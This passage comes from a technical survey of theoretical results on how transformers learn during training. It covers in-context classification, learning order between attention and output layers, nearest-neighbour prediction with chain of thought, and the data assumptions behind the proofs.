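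After training, the queries and keys mostly keep the relevant patterns, each enlarged to a size of order $\sqrt{\log M_1}$. Two inputs with the same relevant pattern have an attention score of order $\log M_1$, which the softmax turns into a power of $M_1$, so nearly all attention goes to the examples that share the query's relevant pattern. In the perceptron, the important neurons respond equally to all relevant patterns but distinguish the two labels. Neither the attention nor the perceptron depends on which pattern has which label in a given task, which explains why the model also works on unseen tasks.

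### Patterns outside the training data

The same mechanism can handle some new patterns. Li and colleagues allow test inputs whose relevant patterns are combinations of the old ones,

$$\mu'=\sum_{i=1}^{M_1}k_i\,\mu_i,\qquad \sum_{i=1}^{M_1}k_i\ge1$$

with the same length as before and at right angles to each other. The new irrelevant patterns must be combinations of the old irrelevant ones. Under these conditions, the error is as low as on familiar patterns.

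The theorem covers $(\mu_1+\mu_2)/\sqrt2$, because its coefficients sum to about 1.41, but not $(\mu_1-\mu_2)/\sqrt2$, which has the same length but coefficients that sum to zero. This difference is probably due to the perceptron. Attention could match either combination with itself, but the perceptron's important neurons point along the average of all relevant patterns, so their response to a new pattern is proportional to the sum of its coefficients.

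In an experiment with a three-layer GPT-2, the classification error stayed below 1% when the coefficients of one test pattern added up to at least 1, and rose when the sum was smaller. The theorem proves only that this condition is sufficient, but the experiment suggests that something like it is also necessary, even in a network with more layers than the theory covers.

Li and colleagues also compared their one-layer transformer with standard classifiers, such as logistic regression and nearest neighbours, fitted to the examples in the prompt. When 80% of the examples had a decisive pattern, the transformer had no significant advantage, but at 60% it needed the fewest examples. The comparison favours the transformer because it had already learned from other prompts which directions to ignore.

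### Removing neurons

Pruning speeds up a trained network by deleting some of its weights. In the trained perceptron, a constant fraction of the neurons have weights of at least constant size, and the rest have weights of order at most $1/\sqrt{M_2}$, where $M_2$ is the number of irrelevant patterns. Li and colleagues prove that deleting all the neurons with small weights leaves an error of order $\epsilon+M_1^{-1/2}$, where $\epsilon$ is the error before pruning. Deleting a fraction $R$ of the neurons with large weights causes an error of at least order $R$.

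In a test on the one-layer model, about 15% of the neurons were small. Deleting neurons from smallest to largest did no harm until roughly that share was gone, after which the error rose steadily. The proved bound hardly constrains this experiment, because $M_1^{-1/2}$ is already 0.41 with six relevant patterns. The saving is also modest, since 85% of the neurons have to stay.

### Words that belong to several concepts

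Both analyses so far keep all features at right angles. Bu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Transformers Harness Multi-Concept Word Semantics for Efficient In-Context Learning*, let related features overlap. A word is a sum of a few features plus Gaussian noise, much as "Ferrari" might combine "car" and "Italian". Each task-relevant concept has two opposite features,

$$\mu^{+}=a+b,\qquad \mu^{-}=a-b$$

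where $a$ is what they share and $b$ is what distinguishes them. Features of different concepts are at right angles. The labels in the prompt are also vectors with this structure. All examples in a prompt share one concept, and the transformer has to say which of the two labels the query has.

Training adjusts separate query and key matrices for the words, and the first perceptron layer for the labels. The value matrix stays fixed at the identity, and the output signs are random and also stay fixed. The query and key matrices again start as multiples of the identity. The loss is cross-entropy, which is standard in practice, plus a penalty on large weights.

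Attention can distinguish the two features only by $b$, because both share $a$. With a cosine of 0.5 between $\mu^+$ and $\mu^-$, as in the simulations, $a$ accounts for three quarters of each feature's squared length. Bu and colleagues show that the weights along $b$ grow while those along $a$ stay near their starting size. The query then attends mostly to examples that share its feature.

The main theorem is that the classification error falls exponentially with the number of training steps, so reaching an error of $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ prompts. In the previous analysis, the number of prompts grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$. Reducing the error from 1% to 0.1% multiplies the earlier bound by 100 and the new bound by 1.5.

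Much of the improvement comes from counting wrong predictions instead of measuring the loss. After an initial period, the average weights, taken over all random choices of training batches, classify every prompt correctly, and so does any run that stays within a fixed distance of that average. The learning rate shrinks over time, so the runs cluster more tightly around the average, and the chance of a run falling outside this distance decreases exponentially. Bu and colleagues call the comparison with the earlier bound informal, because the models differ.

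The trained transformer can also recombine concepts. In one simulation with two concepts, it classified test words that combined the shared part of each concept with the distinguishing part of the other, $a_1\pm b_2$ and $a_2\pm b_1$. The theorem on new words doesn't quite cover this case, because it requires the distinguishing part to be at least as long as the shared part. In training, the shared part is always longer because the two features have a positive inner product, so the theorem as written excludes even the original training words.

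### Easy features before hard ones

Rare features lag behind in the regression task. Harder features can also lag behind, even when all features are equally common, as *Disentangling Feature Structure* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows. Each input in the prompt has two halves, and either half is enough to determine the label. In the easy half, a straight boundary separates the two classes. In the hard half, positive examples are at a point $z$ and negative ones are at $z-\zeta$ or $z+\zeta$, where $\zeta$ is very short. No linear function can separate these, because its value at $z$ is always the average of its values at the two negative points.

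The attention applies a ReLU to each score and divides by the prompt length instead of using softmax, so one example's score doesn't affect another's weight. The trained parameters form a merged key-query matrix with one block for each half of the input, while the value matrix is the identity. The blocks contribute separately to the output and interact only through the shared loss.

In the first stage of training, the easy block learns its feature while the hard block stays close to its initialization. On its own, the hard block has a loss near $\log 2\approx0.69$, the same as guessing. Gong and colleagues then cut the learning rate, and the hard block learns its feature while the easy block keeps what it has learned. They argue that the difference in difficulty causes the two stages and the cut only makes them easier to see, since two easy features would be learned together under the same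 schedule. The theorem does not settle this, because it covers only training with the cut.

The theorem also requires a very large cut in the learning rate, from $\eta_1$ to $\eta_1\lambda^2r^2$, where $\lambda$ is a weight penalty of order $d^{-5/2}$ and $r$ is the length of $\zeta$. For the simulation's values of $d=10$ and $r=10^{-7}$, this is a reduction by a factor of about $10^{19}$, ignoring constants. Gong and colleagues reduced the rate by a factor of only 100, and the two stages still appeared.

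They also fine-tuned GPT-2 on factual questions. After 5 passes through the data, all its answers were grammatically suitable but most were wrong. After 100 passes, most were correct. This resembles the theory's order of learning, with grammar as the easy feature and meaning as the hard one. But GPT-2 had already learned English grammar in pretraining, so the early progress may just reflect learning the answer format. The experiment also tests ordinary fine-tuning, not in-context learning.

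### Nearest neighbours, one step at a time

A single round of attention is enough for all these tasks. It is also enough for copying the label of the example closest to the query. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) proved in *One-Layer Transformer Provably Learns One-Nearest Neighbor In Context* that a softmax layer can learn to do this by gradient descent. However, Wu and Cao (2026) proved in *One-Layer Transformers Provably Learn In-Context K-Nearest Neighbor Prediction* that no fixed weights let a one-layer softmax transformer compute a majority vote among the $K$ nearest examples in a single pass for every prompt, if $K$ is odd, at least 3 and at most $N-2$.

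The reason is that each example's influence on the sign of the output depends only on that example and the query, not on how many other examples are closer. Take $K=3$ and let A, B and C be the three nearest examples, with A the closest. If B and C agree, they must outvote A, so A's influence has to be smaller than theirs combined. Now move two other examples closer to the query than A, and give them opposite labels. A is then the third nearest and has the deciding vote, while B and C no longer count. Flipping A's label must now flip the prediction whatever the labels of B and C, so A's influence has to be larger than theirs combined, which contradicts the first requirement.

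Chain of thought, in which a model generates intermediate steps before its answer, avoids the problem. Here each step is a vector that contains the query, a running total of labels and a record of the examples already used. The transformer picks the nearest unused example, adds its label to the total and marks it as used. All inputs have length 1, so their inner products with the query are between −1 and 1. Marking an example as used lowers its score by 2, which puts it below every unused one:

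| Example | Label | Score in step 1 | Score in step 2 | Score in step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | **0.9** | −1.1 | −1.1 |
| B | −1 | 0.7 | **0.7** | −1.3 |
| C | −1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | **0.4** |
| D | +1 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Running total | | +1 | 0 | −1 |

The bold scores mark the chosen examples. The prediction is −1, although the nearest example alone would give +1.

Wu and Cao train the merged key-query matrix, starting from zero, on the population loss, with the value matrix fixed. The training target is only the result of the first step. By symmetry, two numbers describe the matrix: $\alpha$, which multiplies the inner product of two inputs, and $\beta$, which multiplies the overlap between their records. Gradient descent drives $\alpha$ to infinity, $\beta$ to minus infinity and the ratio $\beta/\alpha$ to −2.

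The ratio $\beta/\alpha$ settles at −2 because the query must not attend to itself. Its score for itself is $\alpha+\beta$, while the nearest example could have a score almost as low as $-\alpha$. If $\beta$ is above $-2\alpha$, the query's score for itself is still the highest in some prompts, and the gradient lowers $\beta$ relative to $\alpha$. If $\beta$ is well below $-2\alpha$, the gradient for $\beta$ almost vanishes while $\alpha$ keeps growing, so the ratio moves back toward −2. The same penalty $\beta$ happens to be just large enough to stop the transformer from attending to examples it has already used in later steps, so it learns the whole procedure without any training on those steps.

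In simulations with 20 examples per prompt, accuracy approached 100% for $K=1$, 3 and 5. Transformers trained to give the answer for $K=3$ or 5 in a single pass did substantially worse. The test prompts supposedly kept all distances to the query at least 0.1 apart, but under the paper's definition 20 examples can't meet that condition unless one of them coincides with the query, so the test probably used a weaker condition. Wu and Cao also trained the value matrix together with the key-query matrix from random weights, and training reached the same solution.

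## Which part of the transformer learns first

Many analyses of in-context learning fix the value matrix and train only the attention scores. Theorists disagree about which part learns first when training also adjusts the output layer, which turns the result of attention into a prediction.

If the output layer starts at zero, it has to change before attention can. By the gradient formula in the first section, a training step changes attention in proportion to $v_a-\bar v_l$, the difference between a token's value and the average value. When the output layer is zero, all values are equal, so attention has no gradient. But attention may start changing after only one step, and the output layer need not converge first.

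### Even pairs: attention settles first

The even-pairs task is to decide whether the pairs ab and ba together occur an even number of times in a string of a's and b's. The string aabba contains one ab and one ba, so its label is +1. The string aab contains only one ab, so its label is −1. Each such pair is a switch between letters, so the total is even exactly when the first and last letters match.

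Huang, Liang and Yang (2025), in *How Transformers Learn Regular Language Recognition*, train a one-layer transformer on all strings of up to $L_{\max}$ letters. Each combination of letter and position has its own embedding, at right angles to the others. Only the last token, $x_L$, sends a query, and the output is

$$T(X)=\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\varphi_\ell\,\langle u,x_\ell\rangle,\qquad \varphi_\ell=\operatorname{softmax}\!\left(\frac{x_\ell^\top W x_L}{\lambda}\right)$$

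Here $W$ is a merged key-query matrix, $u$ combines the value matrix with the linear head, and $\lambda$ is a fixed scaling factor of at least order $L_{\max}^2$. Both $W$ and $u$ start at zero.

The first step changes only $u$. In strings of two or more letters, every letter in every position occurs equally often with each label, so their contributions cancel. One-letter strings always have the label +1, because their first letter is also their last. They raise the value of the first position to $\eta/4$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, and all other values stay at zero.

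Attention has a nonzero gradient from the second step on. Attention to the first token increases when that token matches the last one and decreases when it does not. The first position's positive value pushes every output up, which is wrong for strings labelled −1, so the values of later positions become negative. The second position's value falls fastest because every string of two or more letters has a second position. When the first and last tokens differ, attention therefore comes to favour the second token.

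This phase lasts on the order of $1/(\eta L_{\max})$ steps. By its end, a linear layer could separate the two classes. Suppose the attention weights on a three-letter string are 0.36, 0.33 and 0.31 when the first and last letters match, and 0.30, 0.36 and 0.34 when they do not. With values of 1, −1 and 0, the outputs are 0.03 and −0.06, which have the correct signs.

In the second phase, attention hardly changes. The length of $u$ grows logarithmically with the number of steps, and $u$ turns towards the maximum-margin separator, the shortest vector that gives every string an output with the correct sign and a magnitude of at least 1. The theorem proves that $u$ aligns closely with this separator but not that it fully converges to its direction, because the theorem covers a limited number of steps and its bound on the angle between them does not shrink to zero as $u$ grows. It also bounds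 the loss at a rate of $1/\sqrt t$ after $t$ steps, slower than the $1/t$ in the paper's abstract.

Attention learns first here, but under the theorem's conditions it never moves further than order $1/\lambda$ from uniform, because the softmax divides the scores by $\lambda$. The order of learning also depends partly on the learning rate, which in the first phase is $\lambda$ times higher for $W$ than for $u$. Huang and colleagues then cut the rate for $W$ to match the rate for $u$. They argue that this schedule resembles Adam, which also takes large steps early in training. In their experiment, with strings of up to six letters and $\lambda=2$, they made the cut at step 100, and $u$ began its logarithmic growth at about step 600.

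### Unbounded inputs: attention lags

Yaomengxi Han and Debarghya Ghoshdastidar reach the opposite order in *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs*. Their task is to decide whether a word contains a target symbol $s$, which is one of $d$ symbols. After each symbol, the word ends with probability $1/(d-1)$, so there is no maximum length and half of all words contain $s$. The model has one attention score $\alpha_i$ and one output weight $\beta_i$ per symbol, all starting at zero:

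$$f(w)=\sum_{i=1}^{d}\beta_i\,\gamma_i(w)-1$$

where $\gamma_i(w)$ is the total attention on symbol $i$. The ideal solution has $\beta_s=2$, all other output weights at zero, and a much higher attention score for $s$ than for any other symbol.

At the start, the output is −1 for every word, so only words that contain $s$ produce an error. With 50 symbols, the first step raises $\beta_s$ by $0.04\eta$ and every other output weight by about $0.02\eta$. Attention has no gradient at first, but its gradient then grows in proportion to the gap between $\beta_s$ and the other output weights. By a rough calculation from the same formulas, when that gap reaches 0.1, it is still growing about six times as fast as the gap in attention scores. In joint training with 50 symbols, attention began to move noticeably at about step 31 and was nearly saturated by step 127.

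Han and Ghoshdastidar prove that one attention step followed by training of the output layer fails on this task, for uniform initial attention and any initial output weights chosen without knowledge of the target. A word can change the target's attention score only if it contains the target, and its label is then +1, whichever symbol is the target. If each symbol is made the target in turn, the changes a single word makes to the targets' scores are the changes within one softmax with the same label, so they add up to zero. The step therefore fails to raise the target's score for at least one choice of target.

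Training the output layer cannot fix this. In a constant fraction of long words with a single $s$, that symbol gets less than $4/d$ of the attention, so it barely affects the output unless its output weight $\beta_s$ is of order $d$. But a weight that large causes a very large error on words made up only of $s$. The loss therefore stays above a constant. The proved constant is only 1/6,912, but the training loss in the experiments was 0.72.

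The model learns every target if the output layer is trained for one step, then attention for one step, and then the output layer until it converges. The attention step has to be very large because its gradient is very small. For 50 symbols and a loss of 0.01, the theorem uses an output step of size 20 and an attention step of size more than 25,000. With finite data, on the order of $d\ln d+(\ln d)/\epsilon$ examples are enough to reach a loss of $\epsilon$.

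Han and Ghoshdastidar compared training plans on several tasks. These are average test accuracies over 50 runs from random initialization:

| Training plan | Contains a symbol | Even pairs | Contains two symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both parts together | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Attention only | 50% | 51% | 94% |
| Output only | 86% | 50% | 75% |
| Attention, then output | 76% | 50% | 91% |
| Output, then attention | 100% | 50% | 87% |
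| Output, attention, output | 100% | 100% | 93% |

In the last task, a word must contain two target symbols, and the model has four attention heads. Training attention alone works as well on this task as the plan with two output phases. Han and Ghoshdastidar suggest that the random output weights of some heads already favour a target symbol, so attention has a useful gradient from the start.

Training attention and the output layer together on the even pairs task largely reconciles the two papers' findings. The output layer leads only briefly, then attention grows just as fast and saturates first.

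### Mixtures of linear classifiers

*Transformers Provably Learn Two-Mixture of Linear Classification via Gradient Flow* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies a task in which attention is unnecessary for half of the examples. Each input has three tokens: a group marker, $c_1$ or $c_2$, and two features, $\pm v_1$ and $\pm v_2$. The marker determines which feature's sign is the label. The input $(c_1,v_1,-v_2)$ has label +1, and $(c_2,v_1,-v_2)$ has label −1. If the two signs agree, the marker does not affect the label.

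The transformer has two attention heads, each followed by a ReLU neuron whose output counts toward one of the two labels. When Yang and colleagues trained all the weights together, the neurons aligned with the features from the beginning, while the attention scores changed noticeably only much later. The loss fell early on examples with agreeing signs, but it started to fall on conflicting examples only when the attention scores changed.

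With uniform attention, each head simply adds up the three tokens, apart from a constant factor. The conflicting examples then become

$$\begin{aligned}\text{label }+1:&\quad c_1+v_1-v_2,\quad c_2-v_1+v_2\\ \text{label }-1:&\quad c_1-v_1+v_2,\quad c_2+v_1-v_2\end{aligned}$$

Both pairs sum to $c_1+c_2$, so no linear rule can give the first pair positive outputs and the second pair negative ones. The two ReLU neurons cannot do it either. But the agreeing examples give the neurons a consistent gradient immediately.

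The gradient for attention contains the neuron weights, which start at zero, and the query or key weights, which start at a small random scale $\omega$. Once the neuron weights have grown, the query and key weights amplify each other exponentially, over a time of order $\log(1/\omega)$. Reducing $\omega$ from 0.1 to 0.001 would therefore triple the bound on the delay.

The evidence that neurons learn first comes from the joint-training experiment. The theorem imposes this order by training the neurons, then attention on the conflicting examples alone, and then the neurons again. It also assumes that query and key vectors have infinitely many coordinates. In an experiment with three groups, the transformer still learned the task in stages, but the symmetry the proof relies on disappeared.

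### Small initial weights

Chen and Luo (2025), in *From Condensation to Rank Collapse*, derive an order of learning for binary classification without specifying what the inputs or labels represent. Their transformer has one attention layer and a two-layer perceptron, and all weights start as Gaussian random numbers with a small standard deviation $\varepsilon$. Attention is then almost uniform. If $\bar x$ is the average token, the output is approximately

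$$f(X)\approx \bar x\,W_VW_1W_2$$

where $W_1$ and $W_2$ are the perceptron's weights. This product is of order $\varepsilon^3$. Queries and keys affect the output only through a correction with two more small factors, which makes it of order $\varepsilon^5$. The gradient is therefore of order $\varepsilon^2$ for the values and perceptron, but only $\varepsilon^4$ for the queries and keys. If $\varepsilon=0.01$, the second is about 10,000 times smaller, ignoring the effect of the matrices' dimensions.

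The value and perceptron weights grow first, and their growth accelerates because each matrix multiplies the gradients of the others. Chen and Luo prove that, under a further condition on the signs of the weights, the value weights align with a single direction, the average of the tokens weighted by their labels. They call this condensation. In their synthetic experiment, nearly all the weights met the condition within 200 steps.

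For the next stage, they assume that the values and perceptron have almost stopped changing while the queries and keys are still small. The latter then follow

$$\frac{dW_Q}{dt}=F\,W_K,\qquad \frac{dW_K}{dt}=F^\top W_Q$$

with a fixed matrix $F$ that depends on the data and the other weights. Each direction grows exponentially at a rate given by one of the singular values of $F$, which measure how strongly it stretches different directions. If the two largest are 1 and 0.5, then after a time of 10 the first direction has grown by a factor of about 22,000 and the second by about 150. When the largest singular value is unique, the strongest direction eventually dominates, and both matrices, rescaled to a fixed size, approach rank one. Chen and Luo call this rank collapse. It means that attention initially responds to a single pattern. The equations hold only while the queries and keys are small,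 so they don't imply that attention stays this simple.

Chen and Luo observed the same sequence in a one-layer transformer on synthetic data and in a two-layer transformer on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The synthetic experiment used AdamW, which rescales gradients, so gradient size cannot fully explain the order there. SignGD, which discards gradient size, also trains values before queries and keys.

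### What reverses the order

The output side starts learning first in all these analyses, so the reversal depends on how soon attention starts learning too. Part of the difference comes from initialization. A merged key-query matrix learns slowly only until the output layer has grown. Separate query and key matrices that start small also slow each other down, because the gradient of each is scaled by the other.

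The task affects which part learns first because it determines how much the output layer can learn under uniform attention. The output layer reaches 86% accuracy on the task of finding a symbol, and it can classify the agreeing half of the mixture examples, so its gradient is strong from the start in both cases. On even pairs, it does no better than chance. Most of its gradient cancels, so it learns slowly enough for attention to catch up.

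The high initial learning rate in the even-pairs theorem helps attention learn first too, and the later cut in that rate freezes the attention weights. But attention also settled first when Han and Ghoshdastidar trained jointly on even pairs, so this schedule is probably not the only cause. These explanations are partly inferences, because the papers differ in task, initialization and learning rate all at once.

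### Recovering a teacher model

Training both parts together can recover the exact rule behind the labels. In their work on teacher models, Zhang and colleagues generate the targets with a fixed model

$$f^*(X)=\sigma(V^*XS^*)$$

and add random noise. For each output position, $S^*$ averages $K$ of the $D$ tokens and $V^*$ transforms the average. The function $\sigma$ is the identity, a ReLU or a leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative numbers instead of blocking them. One example of such a teacher is a convolutional layer that averages its results over groups of patches. The transformer, as described earlier, has position-only attention and starts with all weights at zero.

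With Gaussian inputs, the value matrix is always a multiple $C$ of $V^*$. Let $p$ be the share of attention on the correct $K$ positions. If $\sigma$ is the identity, the loss above its minimum is proportional to

$$\frac{(1-Cp)^2}{K}+\frac{C^2(1-p)^2}{D-K}$$

At the start $C=0$, so changing $p$ has no effect and the values have to change first. Under uniform attention, where $p=K/D$, the best choice is $C=1$, so the correct value matrix is optimal before attention has learned anything.

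The share of attention on wrong positions then falls like $1/\sqrt T$ after $T$ steps. The loss depends on the square of this share, so it falls like $1/T$. Zhang and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds of order $KD^4/(\eta T)$, so this rate cannot improve in their setting. Doubling the sequence length $D$ requires 16 times as many steps at the same learning rate, and about 90 times as many at the highest learning rate the theorem allows, because that maximum falls as $D$ grows.

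The recovered model also works on non-Gaussian inputs. If the inputs and targets have bounded average squared size, enough training brings its loss on the new data within any chosen $\epsilon$ of the teacher's. The number of steps in this bound grows as $1/\epsilon^2$.

In a test on MNIST, the teacher was the first layer of a small convolutional network with 71% accuracy. The transformer's value matrix reached a cosine similarity above 0.9 with the teacher's. Its attention matched the teacher's groups of patches except near the edges of the images, where most patches are blank and give the transformer little to learn from.

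Group-sparse tasks are the case $K=1$, in which only one position matters. Zhang, Meng and Cao proved that a transformer can learn the classification version from zero initialization, as described in the section on spatial structure. The teacher-model theorem covers the regression version, in which the target is a number, with the same $1/T$ rate.

### Reaching longer problems with chain of thought

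A transformer that has learned even pairs can also solve parity, the task of deciding whether a string contains an even number of b's, without further training if it runs repeatedly. At each step, it compares the first and last letters, appends a if they match and b if they don't, and then deletes the first letter. From abb, it gets bbb. The first and last letters now match, so it appends a, which means that the number of b's is even. A string of $L$ letters takes $L-1$ steps.

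Huang and colleagues also train a transformer directly on the steps of a similar procedure that keeps all the letters. They find that the gradient vanishes when the transformer trains on these steps alone. Every letter in every position occurs equally often with both labels, so a transformer that starts at zero has zero gradient and stays there. Adding shorter strings with even-pairs labels fixes this, because the one-letter strings among them all have the label +1.

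Parity requires tracking only two states. In *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization*, Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025) study tasks with more states. Each problem gives an initial state and a list of actions, and the transformer writes the state after each action. The transformer has one attention layer and a feedforward network, without positional encodings.

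They prove that gradient descent can learn these tasks from short problems, but how well the result extends to longer ones depends on the actions. If exactly one action leads from any position to any other, as with rotations of a six-position dial, training on problems of constant length is enough for problems of length $d^{c}$, where $d$ is the longest length in the setting and $c$ is a constant between 0 and 1. With permutations, several actions can move an object to the same place (24 of the 120 permutations of five objects move the first object to the third place), and the solvable length exceeds the training length only by a constant factor.

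Yu Huang and colleagues trace this difference to attention. At each step, the transformer has to find the latest state and the next action in a growing text. Attention concentrates sharply on these two items with rotations, but with permutations it also falls on other items and is too diffuse for long problems.

Self-training can overcome this limit. At each stage, the transformer solves problems near the longest length it can handle and trains on the steps it wrote. Each stage provably doubles that length, so eight stages take it from length 4 to length 1,024. In experiments with permutations of five objects, several rounds of self-training raised accuracy on long problems to the level reached on rotations.

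## What the theories assume about data

Theorists choose a data distribution partly because it makes a proof possible. Five of the analyses make these choices:

| Analysis | Tokens | Signal | Noise | Orthogonality | Sparsity | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jelassi and colleagues | $D$, in groups of $C$ | One direction, present throughout one group | Gaussian, plus stray copies of the signal | Gaussian part to the signal | Few stray copies | Sign of the signal in that group |
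| Hongkang Li and colleagues, vision | $L$ | Two patterns, which can share an image | Small error on each token | Approximate, through the starting weights | None | Majority vote |
| Yu Huang and colleagues, regression | $N$ examples and a query | $K$ features | None | Between all features | None | Linear function, new in each prompt |
| Jiang and colleagues | $M$ | One vector per label | Gaussian, one token much longer than the rest | Between the signals, and to the noise | One dominant noise token | Which signal is present |
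| Bingrui Li and colleagues, SignGD | 2 | One vector, with the label's sign | Gaussian on $s$ coordinates | Signal to noise | Signal on one coordinate, noise on $s$ | Sign of the signal |

The task in *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs* doesn't fit this scheme. Its inputs are strings of any length, and the transformer has to recognise which of them belong to a star-free language, which is a set of strings defined by a certain simple kind of rule.

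Some assumptions in the table only simplify the algebra, but the results depend on others and would change if the data didn't satisfy them.

### Orthogonality

A gradient step on one token also changes the value of every token that overlaps with it. If signal and noise are orthogonal, signal learning and noise memorisation affect separate inner products, so a proof can treat them separately. Jelassi and colleagues give this as their reason for keeping the Gaussian noise orthogonal to the signal.

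Ordinary Gaussian noise would have a small random component along the signal. Suppose there are 20 training examples with 1,024 coordinates per token, and the signal is one fifth as long as a noise token. By the time gradient descent has moved each noise token's value by 1 towards its label, it has also moved the signal's value by about 0.8. The random overlaps shift the signal's value by only about 0.03, because the shifts from different examples partly cancel. Sakamoto and Sato prove benign overfitting with noise that overlaps the signal, so assuming orthogonality seems to be mainly a convenience in this case.

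Overlap matters more when it depends on the label. If each noise token had a component of the same size, always pointing against the true signal, the 20 shifts would add up to about 0.13 and would grow in proportion to the number of examples instead of its square root. The noise patches of Zou and colleagues contain a reversed signal of this kind, which is part of why Adam generalises poorly on them.

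In the regression task of Yu Huang and colleagues, features are easier to tell apart when they are orthogonal. Attending to the wrong one of two orthogonal features gives an average loss of 1. If the cosine between the features is 0.9, their labels are similar and the same mistake gives an average loss of only 0.1, so learning to separate them reduces the loss less. An update that raises the score for one of these similar features also raises the score for the other.

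### Sparsity and the choice of axes

Gradient descent on the transformer from the first section depends on the tokens only through their lengths and the angles between them. Rotating the whole data set therefore makes no difference, apart from the random draw of the initial weights. A token with one non-zero coordinate is equivalent to a token of the same length with a thousand non-zero coordinates, as long as the angles to the other tokens stay the same.

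SignGD treats each coordinate separately, so rotating the data can change what it learns. Suppose the signal is $(1,0)$, the noise is $(0,1)$, and the loss falls fastest in the direction $(3,1)$. SignGD keeps only the signs of these coordinates and moves by $(1,1)$, equally far along the signal and the noise.

Rotating everything by 45 degrees changes the signal to $(0.71,0.71)$, the noise to $(-0.71,0.71)$, and the direction of steepest descent to $(1.41,2.83)$. Both coordinates of the descent direction are still positive, so SignGD again moves by $(1,1)$, which is now the direction of the signal.

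| Movement along | Gradient descent, either axes | SignGD, original axes | SignGD, rotated axes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | 3 | 1 | 1.41 |
| Noise | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The task is the same in both cases, but SignGD learns signal and noise equally fast in one and only signal in the other. A theorem about SignGD therefore has to specify how the data lie relative to the coordinate axes. Bingrui Li and colleagues put the signal on one coordinate and the noise on a small random set of others. This lets every inner product in their proof change by a fixed amount at each step. They say the results extend easily to signals with a small, constant number of non-zero coordinates.

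Whether a signal is sparse in practice depends on the input. A one-hot encoding gives each word its own coordinate, but a wheel in a photograph covers many pixels.

Jiang and colleagues assume a different kind of sparsity, in which a few tokens dominate each example. Their theorem assumes that one noise token is $5\sqrt M$ times as long as the others. They defend this by pointing to the sparse attention and activations observed in real transformers. Since they use ordinary gradient descent, it doesn't matter which coordinates the long token occupies.

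### The checks on dense and overlapping noise

Bingrui Li and colleagues tested their assumptions in four versions of the simulation described earlier, all with 2,000 coordinates and 20 training examples. The noise had either 80 or 800 non-zero coordinates, which in two of the versions could include the signal's coordinate. They present the results as plots and conclude that the theory holds in all four versions.

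A rough count suggests why dense noise made little difference. With 80 non-zero coordinates per noise token, the noise's value initially grows about 12 times as fast as the signal's. With 800, the sum of a noise token's absolute entries rises from 14 to 45, which should make the noise's value grow faster. But about eight examples then share each coordinate, and they often push its weight in opposite directions. With both changes, the noise's value initially grows about 16 times as fast as the signal's, so sparse noise makes the proof easier but isn't necessary for the effect.

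Both settings test only very mild non-orthogonality. In the sparse setting, each noise token has a 4% chance of overlapping the signal's coordinate, so on average fewer than one noise token in the whole training set does. In the dense setting, about eight noise tokens overlap it, but a typical noise entry is only 0.07, compared with 1 for the signal. The overlap doesn't depend on the label in either setting.

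All four settings put the signal in a single coordinate, and this assumption probably matters most. Suppose the signal had the same length but were spread evenly over all 2,000 coordinates, with the dense noise at right angles to it. Every example pushes the signal in the same direction, so after averaging over the training set it contributes about 0.022 to each coordinate. The noise partly cancels and contributes about 0.010. The signal then determines nearly all the signs, and by this estimate its value initially grows about 30 times as fast as the noise's. SignGD's poor generalisation in this model may therefore depend on an unusually concentrated signal.

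They also tried ten tokens per example, five containing the signal and five with independent noise. Attention again ended up on the noise, with all ten tokens in each training example attending almost entirely to the same noise token, though which one varied between examples. That token's query and key noise had the same sign as the query signal, as in the two-token theory. When trained with gradient descent, the model fitted the same data while its queries and keys hardly changed, even with a learning rate of 1.

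This supports extending the theory to longer inputs, but the signal still made up half of each example. In an image where one patch in a hundred is relevant, the signal would receive much less attention at the start of training, and the experiment doesn't cover that case.

### A single clean signal

When one vector determines the label, every example pushes the signal's value in a consistent direction from the first step. Proofs that compare how fast the model learns signal and noise early in training rely on this consistency, which may not hold when the label depends on a combination of features.

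Suppose an example contains $\pm v_1$ and $\pm v_2$, with all four combinations equally common, and the label is the product of the two signs. Each sign then agrees with the label in exactly half of the examples, so under uniform attention and with outputs near zero, the gradients on each feature's value cancel across examples. A network could still learn the task through nonlinear neurons or attention, but not by gradually amplifying one feature. Examples with conflicting features present a similar obstacle in the mixture of classifiers that Yang and colleagues studied.

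Features can also compete when each is enough to identify the class, as wheels and headlights are for a car in Allen-Zhu and Li's ensemble model. A model with a single signal cannot capture this competition, because the signal competes only with noise. The majority-vote labels of Hongkang Li and colleagues are somewhat more realistic, since they allow one image to contain evidence for both classes.

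The inputs must also contain statistical evidence of the structure the network is supposed to learn. When Jelassi and colleagues made all patches independent, their transformer classified accurately without finding the groups of patches.

### Symmetry reduces training to a few coordinates

*Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) shows how much simplicity can come from symmetry in the data. In the tasks it covers, a transformer continues a text by looking up information in its context. In the simplest task, the text contains pairs such as "ab" and "gh" and ends with "a", and the transformer has to predict "b". The theory also covers chains of look-ups and matches between longer sequences.

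The common tokens form fixed pairs of associated tokens. The pairs are interchangeable, so if the tokens are renamed in a way that keeps partners together, each text is as likely as its renamed version. With 1,000 tokens in 500 pairs, a matrix that scores every token against itself and every other token has a million entries. If the matrix's starting values have the same symmetry, the argument that reduced the attention scores of Jelassi and colleagues to three values also leaves only three here: one for a token with itself, one for a token with its partner, and one for everything else. If the token vectors also sum to zero, adding the same number to every entry has no effect, so two coordinates are enough.

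Musat and colleagues extend this argument to several layers and attention heads. They also give each block of text a random positional offset, so that only relative positions within a block can matter.

For a two-layer transformer with one head per layer, 28 coordinates describe all the trained weights:

- The first layer has four. They measure how strongly a token attends to the same token, its partner, the same position and the previous position.
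- The second layer has 16. It can make the same four comparisons, and both the query and the key can use either the original input or the output of the first head.
- The output layer has eight. It can read four combinations of earlier outputs and predict either the token it finds there or that token's partner.

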